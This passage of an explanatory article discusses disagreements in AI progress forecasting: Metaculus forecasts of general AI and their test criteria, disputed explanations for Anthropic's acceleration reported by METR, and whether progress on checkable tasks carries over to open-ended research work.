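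Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of test. Users of Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and revise predictions, forecast when the first general AI system will appear. Their median forecast was about 50 years away around 2020 and about five years away by early 2025. The median date has since moved a few years later, although models have continued to improve. To qualify, a single system must hold a long conversation without being recognised as a machine, do well on academic and programming tests, and assemble a model car from its instructions. A forecaster can expect very fast progress in software and still give a late date because of the car.

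Forecasters also disagree about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. He adds that, judging by the public record, much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. Outsiders have little chance of deciding between these explanations, because Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence from its report.

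The widest disagreement is over how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to other work. The choice of a research direction, for example, may take months to prove right or wrong, so it provides no quick feedback for training or testing. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.
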